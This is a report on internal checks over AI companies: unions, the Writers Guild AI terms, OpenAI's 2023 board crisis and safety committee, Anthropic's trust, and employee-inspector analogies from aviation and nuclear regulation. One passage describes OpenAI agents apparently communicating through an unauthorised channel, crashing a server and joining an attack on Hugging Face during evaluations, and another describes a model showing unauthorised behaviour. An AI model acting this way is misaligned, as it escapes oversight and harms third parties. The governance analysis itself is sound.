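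Employees without a union also have some protection. The Act lets them act together for "mutual aid or protection", which usually means their protest must relate in some way to their own interests as employees. A petition about harassment clearly qualifies, but one about the people a drone might kill is much harder to bring under this protection unless the signatories can link it to their own duties or working conditions.

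A 1953 Supreme Court case shows how narrow the protection can be. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes as second-rate and did not mention the dispute. The station fired them, and the Court upheld the firings because the leaflets disparaged the product without any visible link to working conditions. An engineer who publicly calls her company's model unsafe could be in the same position, though a whistleblower law might protect her if she tells the right official.

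The law is not entirely settled. The acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, its chief prosecutor, thought Google had arguably violated the National Labor Relations Act by firing three employees who had campaigned against its work for a border agency. A different administration could easily take another view. The Act also excludes supervisors, so it does not protect many of the senior researchers whose departure would hurt a company most.

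### A union that cannot bargain

Google employees in the United States formed the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. It began with a little over 200 members at a company of more than 100,000. Many of its founders had protested against Maven or taken part in the 2018 walkout, and they wanted a say in what Google built as well as in how it treated people. The founders did not seek a union election, which they would almost certainly have lost. As Sum and colleagues explain, this makes it a minority union. Members join voluntarily and pay dues, but the union can't negotiate a collective agreement.

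Minority status gives the union some advantages. It can accept contractors, whom Google does not count as its employees, and campaign on any subject, including those Google has no legal duty to discuss. The union also gives activists money, legal advice and colleagues in other offices. Stan notes that its members rallied for job protections in July 2026. But the union had no legal means of making Google discuss the Pentagon contract that spring, so it could do little more than help employees petition.

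In April 2023, contractors in Austin, Texas, who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionise. The US labour board decided that Google was their joint employer, but Google disagreed and refused to bargain. The contractors lost their jobs in February 2024 when their contract with Google ended. Google said it had simply expired. The DeepMind staff have a stronger position because Google employs them directly and would struggle to replace them.

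### How Hollywood writers put limits on AI

The best evidence that a union can do some of a regulator's work comes from American film and television. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 screenwriters, asked the studios to regulate the use of AI on its members' projects. According to the guild, the studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. The writers went on strike for 148 days, starting on 2 May.

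The contract they won contains several rules about generative AI:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material.
- A studio cannot treat AI output as source material, such as a novel that a screenwriter adapts.
- A studio cannot make a writer use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

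The rule about source material matters because screenwriters generally earn less, and may get a smaller credit, for adapting or rewriting something than for writing an original script. Without the rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a bad first draft in a few minutes and then hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The contract lets studios experiment with AI, but they can't use it to cut a writer's pay or credit in this way.

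If a studio breaks the rules, the writer or the guild can file a claim, and an independent arbitrator can order the studio to pay. The guild already employs people who handle disputes over pay and credits, so enforcing the AI terms did not require a new institution. The main weakness is that violations can be hard to detect. A producer could present a chatbot's plot as her own idea, and the writer might never find out.

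These terms nearly meet the definition of a substitute. No American law at the time gave writers the same protections, the studios had not wanted to grant them, and an outsider could enforce them. However, they were less durable than a law because the contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to negotiate over AI again within three years.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, ended its strike in November 2023 with a contract that requires studios to get performers' consent and pay them when creating digital replicas of them. The union's video game performers went on strike in July 2024 and ratified a new agreement a year later. It has similar consent rules and also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use their replicas to continue production without them.

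The writers had less success in stopping companies from training AI on their scripts. The 2023 contract only preserved the guild's right to argue that such training was illegal. The companies that train most large models had not signed the contract, so it did not bind them. In December 2024 the guild complained that the studios, which own the copyright in most scripts, had done nothing to stop AI companies from taking them. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney the following June, but they chose to do so as copyright owners, and the guild could not have forced them to.

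### Why the writers succeeded

The writers had good reason to give up five months of income, because AI threatened their pay, their credits and possibly their careers. Their demands were therefore about terms of employment, which American studios have to discuss. Staff who oppose a military contract or a risky release are mostly trying to protect strangers rather than themselves. Some will make large sacrifices for that, as Liguori did, but it is a lot to expect from most employees.

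The guild also covered nearly the whole industry. Hundreds of companies had signed its contract, and its rules forbid members to write for companies that haven't. A studio that disliked the AI terms could not easily hire good writers elsewhere, and its main competitors had accepted the same limits. Google's departure from Maven had no such effect because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

An industry-wide union agreement would also give AI companies a legally safer way to act together. Turner wanted Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to resist the Pentagon jointly, but competitors who agree to refuse a customer may break antitrust law. American law gives employers much more freedom to bargain jointly with a union. However, the employers must be willing, and no frontier AI company has yet recognised a union for its researchers. Any such agreement would also have to deal with employment, so it could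 plausibly include a right to refuse certain work but not a joint ban on selling to the military.

The strike quickly stopped production. Late-night talk shows went off the air on the first night, and studios soon ran short of finished scripts. Actors joined the picket lines in July, which shut down most of the remaining filming. By September the studios faced gaps in their release schedules.

AI researchers could delay a company's next model, which might cost it a great deal, but its existing models would keep earning money. Companies also use those models to do a growing share of their research. Hollywood writers made their deal while AI was still bad at writing scripts. Some DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

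## Boards and safety committees

Unlike a union, which has to win concessions from managers, a formal oversight body can in principle tell them what to do. Such a body is a board, trust or committee with written powers over a company's decisions. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release if it thinks the model is dangerous, which no American regulator can currently do. But formal power can fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, and the staff got the decision reversed within five days.

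### What it takes to overrule management

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days, and its testers think the release is reckless. A safety committee can help only if it hears about the testers' results. If it relies on briefings from the managers who want the release, it will learn only what they think is worth mentioning. It therefore needs a way to get information without going through them, such as the right to read documents or question staff. It also needs enough time and help to understand what it reads.

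The committee also needs the power to delay or stop the release. Without it, managers can ignore the committee's advice. A power to delay is weaker than a veto, but even a two-week delay would give employees, directors or reporters time to react.

The other features protect that power. Independent appointment matters because a chief executive who picks the members can choose people who already agree with the company's plans. Members also need protection from removal, because otherwise they may be dismissed after their first unwelcome decision. A duty to publish discourages the company from overruling the committee and lets outsiders see whether the committee ever objects to anything.

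If a body lacks one of these features, the others may be much less useful. A committee can do little with a veto if nobody tells it about the decisions it could block. OpenAI's board in 2023 had more formal power than any of the other bodies discussed here, but it had poor information and gave almost no explanation of its actions.

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a commercial arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge, with a duty to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity. Investors could not remove the directors. By November 2023 the board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside it.

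The crisis took less than a week:

- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, found out minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.
- Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, who had held the job for two days.
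- On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. OpenAI employees released a letter telling the directors to reinstate the two men and resign. Otherwise, the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
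- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. But the staff got the chief executive they wanted and removed most of the directors who had dismissed him.

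The letter worked because nearly everyone was threatening to leave, the threat was believable, and losing them would have ruined the company. Much of this pressure came from Microsoft's offer, which meant that employees could quit without having to look for another job. The offer also left the directors with little to protect, because staff who moved to Microsoft would have gone on building similar systems at a company where the nonprofit had no authority.

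Money is one explanation for the staff's near-unanimity. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Anyone expecting to become a millionaire within weeks had a strong reason to want the company restored. According to later reports, some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and few wanted to work at Microsoft. But financial interest can't be separated from the other motives, because people who admired Altman or believed in OpenAI's work stood to gain from the same outcome.

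The board also gave employees very little reason to support it. It gave neither the public nor the staff any examples of what Altman had concealed. According to the employees' letter, the directors told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true, since a nonprofit set up to make AI safe might do better to close a dangerous company than to keep it open. But it sounded reckless to employees who had just lost their chief executive without an explanation.

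Toner gave more detail in 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them. In 2025 testimony, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. So the board had material it could have used to make its case, although disclosing it might have exposed the people who supplied it.

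The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for the new board, gave a different account. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not release the full report, and Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

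If WilmerHale was right that the crisis was not about a dangerous model, the staff did not overrule a safety decision, but they showed that they could. The directors' job was to restrain management, and most employees sided with management against them. In the United States, a banking regulator can order the removal of a bank's executive for serious misconduct, and the bank's staff cannot force the regulator out by threatening to quit. OpenAI's directors had comparable formal authority, but they needed the staff to stay.

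Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called for government regulation instead.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its current safety committee six months after the crisis. It was weak at first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that Altman helped lead it and that its task was to make recommendations to the full board. That September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI put the committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Altman was no longer a member. According to The Decoder, the new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

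The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, but they allowed it on conditions, including that the committee stay with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

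The wording on thresholds lets the committee act on a concern that the company's safety rules are too lax, even when nobody has broken them. But the committee has to hear the concern first, and OpenAI's published policy describes no way for employees to raise it with the committee directly.

The agreements also try to keep the committee's chair independent. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its board receives about safety decisions. Fortune (2025) noted that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names only two people, Kolter and the attorney general, Rob Bonta. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

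The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data before a final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's compliance with the agreements.

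This is more than any other safety body at an AI company has publicly shown, but it is hard to judge because Kolter did not say which models the committee held up, for how long, or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee's authority. It could also mean that the delays were short and managers didn't mind them. In that case, the delays don't show that the committee could hold up a model over managers' objections, as a substitute for a regulator must be able to do.

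The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised doubts about the information the committee was receiving. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it, and the evaluations resumed three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

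At each of these points, somebody at OpenAI decided to continue. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation, which is useful but different from preventing the attack.

The committee's written powers may also be poorly suited to this kind of accident. The agreements mention halting a release, but these models caused damage during internal tests, before any release. The committee also oversees development, and its power to require safety measures might extend to stopping a test. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. It is also unknown whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

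Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company that can run more than a thousand agents in one evaluation. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. But if the Foundation sees itself mainly as a grantmaker, it may not hire the people the committee needs.

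In 2025 Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helps to lead the coalition, raised a different worry. A summary of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes the committee as having "real teeth" but says it may lack the will to use them. One reason for concern is that nine of the 11 directors on the Foundation's board, which oversees the committee, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy scorecard published a year after the restructuring. These nine are supposed to put the mission first while also looking after a business.

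The second director who sits only on the Foundation's board is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, which seems fair. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't verify most of the committee's own work.

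OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a week before his appointment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company said it had significantly strengthened its protections. On 28 September it delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

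Researchers raised a problem through an ordinary internal complaint, and the company held back a flagship product. But managers had several reasons to want the delay. Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. This apparent success is therefore little evidence of what researchers could have done if managers had wanted to go ahead.

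### Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, but it has no power over models. The number of directors it can elect was designed to grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain steps that could significantly change the company.

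The Trust would be a slow remedy for the release due in ten days. The trustees would have to learn of the problem, decide that the directors were handling it badly, replace enough of them, and wait for the new board to instruct the chief executive. The Trust is better suited to a longer disagreement, such as the one over unreleased models in late 2026. Directors may also behave differently because they know the trustees can replace them, though outsiders could not see this.

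The Trust's visible effect has been on who sits on the board. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It has not publicly stopped a release or reversed a decision. Christiano, who has now served on oversight bodies at two competing companies, was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

Critics of the Trust have focused on how secure it is. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' agreement, but did not say how large. The company called this a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Enough investors acting together could also use it to remove the trustees' power, and they might do so if a dispute threatened the value of their shares.

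Google DeepMind's founders tried for years to get stronger oversight. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes and to agree to set up an ethics board. Google never published the board's membership. The founders then negotiated for a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, so that Google would not have sole control of very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to the new structure.

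DeepMind has relied on internal councils. As the company has described them, its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works on extreme risks from future systems. Many council members help build or manage the models, so they are well placed to understand them but are not independent. The principles they apply can also be rewritten by executives, as Google's executives did in 2025.

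DeepMind does not appear to have announced that either council stopped a release, but reviewers at Google have stopped other projects. Reuters reported in 2021 that the risk of bias had led a Google Cloud committee to turn down work for a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. Google did not need the business in that case or when it reportedly withdrew from a military drone contest in 2026.

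### Google's external council and Axon's ethics board

Two companies asked outsiders for advice and quickly ran into trouble. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members. They would meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition, but would have no power over Google's decisions.

Google had chosen the members itself. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition for her removal, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 employees signed it. Some people also objected to another member, who ran a drone company. One of the eight members had already withdrawn. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, after nine days and before it had met, saying that it could not function as intended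 "in the current environment".

Some of Google's defenders argued that a council on AI ought to include conservatives, since they are a large part of the public that AI affects. The petitioners replied that James's views disqualified her from advising on technology that could harm the people she had spoken against. The staff showed that they could easily destroy a body that had no legal protection and whose members they had not helped to choose. They had asked Google to remove one person, and Google ended up with no outside council. The council would probably not have changed much, since it was to meet only four times a year and had no authority.

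Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up a more substantial AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was unreliable and less accurate for some groups, and Axon agreed. The board published its reasoning, so anyone could check whether the company followed the advice.

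In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. The board had received almost no warning and had asked the company not to make the announcement.

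Nine of the 12 members resigned within days. They objected to the drone, which they thought would put schools under constant surveillance without stopping mass shootings, and to the way Smith had gone around them. Axon paused the project at about the same time. Smith said the drone had only ever been an idea and was a long way from a product.

Axon's advisory board had more effect through its members' resignations than through its vote. This was exit of the kind Hirschman described, with the reasons clearly stated. The members had other jobs, whereas an employee who resigns loses a salary. But an advisory board can resign only once, and when Axon went on to form a new advisory council, the people most willing to oppose the company were no longer there to see what it planned next.

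### Turner's Review Body for Google

Alex Turner tried to design a committee that would depend on staff for its power, as part of his campaign against Google's Pentagon contract. He later published a version that any company could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Under its two standards, a company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless a person makes a real judgment about each attack, and it may not profile people from bulk data unless there is already a specific reason to investigate them.

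A seven-member Review Body would assess government contracts against these standards. The company's chief scientist would appoint the members: at least four from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with governments, and one from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of war. They would spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and have at least four full-time staff. Two or three members would hold security clearances, so they could examine classified contracts and give the others an unclassified summary.

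Google's April 2026 contract shows how this would have worked:

1. A researcher on the Review Body decides that a contract for "any lawful use" could plausibly involve targeting or profiling, so the company can't sign it without a review.
2. The members have ten business days once they have all the documents, and can extend this by up to ten more. If they issue no finding by then, the contract may go ahead.
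3. They find that it does not comply. The terms don't require human control over each attack, and the model would run on a sealed network where the company could neither monitor it nor switch it off.
4. The finding goes to the chief scientist within two business days. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive can decide to sign anyway, and must explain that decision in writing.
5. If a majority of the Review Body still disagrees, the decision counts as an override. A yearly report tells all the company's AI staff how many overrides there were and how senior the people responsible were.

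The Review Body therefore could not have blocked the contract. Turner deliberately made it advisory and tried to make the plan easy for the sales team to accept. He included provisions he was prepared to give up in negotiations, such as letting a large majority of members take a finding to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Review Body's only binding power would have been to veto the removal of tools for monitoring and suspending a customer's use.

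The best part of the design is that staff can use the findings. An employee assigned to a government project could ask whether it complied and get an answer within ten business days. If the answer was that leaders had overridden a finding against the project, the company could not require the employee to keep working on it or hold a transfer request against them. In 2026 many Google employees did not know that the Pentagon contract existed. Under this plan, the people working on it could have learned that their colleagues had judged it unacceptable, and could have refused the work without resigning.

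Turner's proposal also included rules to stop a company from quietly getting rid of the committee. Managers would have to give all AI staff 30 days' notice before abolishing it, cutting its budget or narrowing its remit, and tell them about any unresolved findings. A member who resigned over a disagreement could write to the same staff without asking permission. If the chief scientist left, the committee's chair would take over the power to appoint members. Jeff Dean left Google about four months after Turner sent in the proposal, so that last rule would soon have mattered.

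The plan has weak points. The yearly report might reach staff many months after the company had signed a contract, when protest is least likely to work. It would give the number of overrides but not the reasons, so employees who saw "one override" would not know which customer it concerned. Only people assigned to that project could find out more. A company could also wait for the anger to pass, as several did after 2018.

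Turner wanted to reassure the company's lawyers by having one of them attend every discussion, so that the records would be legally privileged and people suing the company could not obtain them. This may not work, since American courts do not treat a conversation as privileged just because a lawyer was present, and they are reluctant to let a company reveal the helpful parts and withhold the rest. If it did work, it would hide the Review Body's findings from the victims of a misused system, and perhaps from a regulator.

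### How the bodies compare

| Body | Access to information | Power to delay or stop | Independent appointment | Protection from removal | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Poor, by Toner's account | Could dismiss the chief executive | Directors chose new directors, but three of the six worked for the company | Strong on paper | None |
| OpenAI's safety committee, 2026 | Chair can attend company board meetings; no known staff | Can halt a release | Foundation board appoints; nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Agreements with two states keep the committee in place | None of its own; the company must report yearly on its mission |
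| Anthropic's Trust | Notice of some major decisions | Indirect, by replacing directors | Trustees choose their successors | A large majority of shareholders can change the Trust | No regular public reports |
| DeepMind's councils | Good, because members are insiders | Depends on executives | None | None | None |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Whatever Google chose to share | None | None | None | Google planned a summary report |
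| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Good until Axon bypassed it | None | Limited | None | Published its advice |
| Turner's Review Body (proposed) | Full contract terms | Can delay for up to 20 business days | Chief scientist appoints | 30 days' notice to staff | Yearly report to AI staff only |

None of the seven has all five features in full. The bodies with real power publish little, while the one that published the most, Axon's, could only advise. This is probably because a company that gives a committee either a veto or the freedom to criticise it in public has a reason to withhold the other.

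*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those are binding, and its resources. The paper offers options rather than a single best model because each choice has drawbacks. Outsiders, for instance, are more independent but know less about the company. The paper's emphasis on resources applies well to OpenAI, whose committee has the strongest written powers of any current body but may have nobody to help it use them.

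Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, shows how much control a company will give up. Meta funded the board through a separate trust, and the board publishes its rulings, which Meta must follow in individual cases. But restoring or removing one post has little effect on Meta's business. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without waiting for the board's advice, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

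Demis Hassabis drew a more pessimistic conclusion from DeepMind's long negotiations with Google. He reportedly came to doubt that any oversight board would act well "when it came to the crunch", and to think it was better to have trustworthy people with a seat at the table. He has a point, because directors can be badly informed, frightened or wrong even under a detailed charter. Four of OpenAI's directors did act, rightly or wrongly, and three of them lost their seats.

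Turner answers that an executive involved in the decision faces the same pressure with worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with the people he would have to oppose. Nobody outside the discussions can see what he argued for, either. Hassabis was such an executive when Google signed the Pentagon contract, and the terms that became public contained no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. He may have prevented something worse, but staff can't check that. Trust in one person is also hard to pass on. When Hassabis stopped running DeepMind in August 2026, employees who had relied on his judgment had to decide whether to trust someone else's.

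A company's promises about an oversight body are also more reliable if someone outside the company can enforce them. OpenAI made its commitments about the safety committee to two attorneys general, and Bonta's office is now investigating the Hugging Face attack. The committee is therefore partly a product of external regulation, and OpenAI would find it harder to abolish than one it had set up by itself. By contrast, if Google adopted Turner's plan and then dissolved the Review Body without giving 30 days' notice, the staff could protest, but no public official would have an agreement to enforce.

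## Employees as safety inspectors in aviation, nuclear power and mining

In some industries, the law gives a company's own employees a role in government safety enforcement. Engineers on Boeing's payroll sign safety findings on behalf of the US government, and coal miners can call in a federal inspector and accompany them through the mine. No AI company's staff have a similar role, so these industries offer the best evidence of what employees can do with a regulator's backing.

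### How manufacturers' engineers certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. For more than 50 years it has therefore relied on delegated inspection, in which a regulator authorises a company's own employees to carry out checks on the regulator's behalf.

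Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to run a special unit whose members test and inspect the design and decide whether it meets federal standards. The FAA is then supposed to review their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it issues a certificate. At the time of the 737 MAX, the members of Boeing's unit were called authorised representatives. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and some also worked as Boeing's technical experts.

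The FAA meant to delegate routine matters to manufacturers and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself, but it delegated much more. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. For the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

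### What investigators found at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

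Boeing engineers had foreseen much of this. In June 2016 some of them asked how MCAS would respond to faulty sensor data and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Their colleagues largely dismissed the questions or did not address them properly. The House committee also found several cases in which authorised representatives tried to raise important safety issues inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA, because no rule required them to. So the people the government had appointed to watch the company used the same channel as any worried employee, and managers could ignore them in the same way.

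Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Of the more than 520 respondents, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", four-fifths of them more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from answering to both Boeing and the FAA. The congressional report, written by Democratic staff, is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but these figures are Boeing's own. They measure perceived pressure, not how often representatives signed findings they doubted.

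When members of Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Pressure was widespread even so, and the same could be true at an AI company with a well-known hotline.

FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2020 survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Boeing could also argue that it had met the FAA's written standards. After the first crash, a draft internal FAA review concluded that Boeing's handling of MCAS, including what it had told the agency, complied with the regulations.

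Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, not one of the FAA's representatives. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted employees were skipping established procedures, and recommended stopping the production line. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. When he said that the military would stop in such circumstances, the programme head replied, by Pierson's account, that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson retired early that August, and Boeing continued to increase production. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

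### How Congress changed delegation

Congress kept delegated inspection but tried to make the inspectors more independent. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, gave the FAA the power to approve each new member of a manufacturer's inspection unit. It also gave unit members FAA advisers and barred companies from forbidding them to talk to the agency. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers can face civil penalties for interfering with unit members' work, and reports of interference must reach the FAA. The agency must now check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings on a critical design feature.

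Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on unit members.

The new rules seem to have helped, but only partly. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had left managers fewer chances to interfere. However, managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. Some of this risk will probably remain as long as the company employs its inspectors.

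The month before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused doorway had blown off a MAX in flight because the factory had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX production. The FAA could do this without persuading anyone at the company, whereas Pierson could only ask for a pause in 2018.

### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed procedures for handling employees' disagreements. It covers the NRC's own staff and contractors, but engineers at power stations cannot use it. It is still a useful model because it covers cases where an expert thinks the people responsible have made a dangerous mistake but nobody has broken a rule, which OpenAI's policy handles loosely.

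The procedure begins once the agency has taken an official position, such as letting a reactor keep running. (A separate process covers objections to drafts.) Under the rules that the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023, it works like this:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first. If that fails, they file a "differing professional opinion", which explains what is wrong with the agency's position, what could happen if it stands, and what to do instead. They can also suggest people to review it.
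2. A programme manager decides within about 10 working days whether the procedure covers the issue, and may try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, usually of three, reviews the case. One member normally comes from the employee's list. Nobody on the panel may have authority over the employee, and people who helped form the disputed position should stay off it if possible. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee and ignores their possible motives.
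4. The panel aims to report within 75 working days. Its conclusions do not bind the senior manager who then decides, usually the head of the office that took the position in the first place. That manager must give a written decision with reasons.
5. The employee has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's top official or to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.
6. When the case closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file. Managers decide whether to do so, and can remove sensitive parts.

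Employees can work on their case during paid work hours. Unlike staff under Turner's plan for Google, they must still carry out the decision they disagree with.

The main weakness is speed. The NRC aims to decide within 135 working days, or about six months, and an appeal can take nearly four more months. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a case in which a backup generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without that generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and some of its staff filed differing opinions. A case that took the full 135 working days would have ended months after the extension ran out. The rules let the agency move faster when safety requires it, but an AI release due next month would need something closer to Turner's ten days.

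Staff can also go through the whole procedure and lose. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that its reactors should shut down until the owner had shown that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion, and then his appeal, in 2014. He did get a reasoned answer from people who had to engage with his argument, which Turner did not get from Google.

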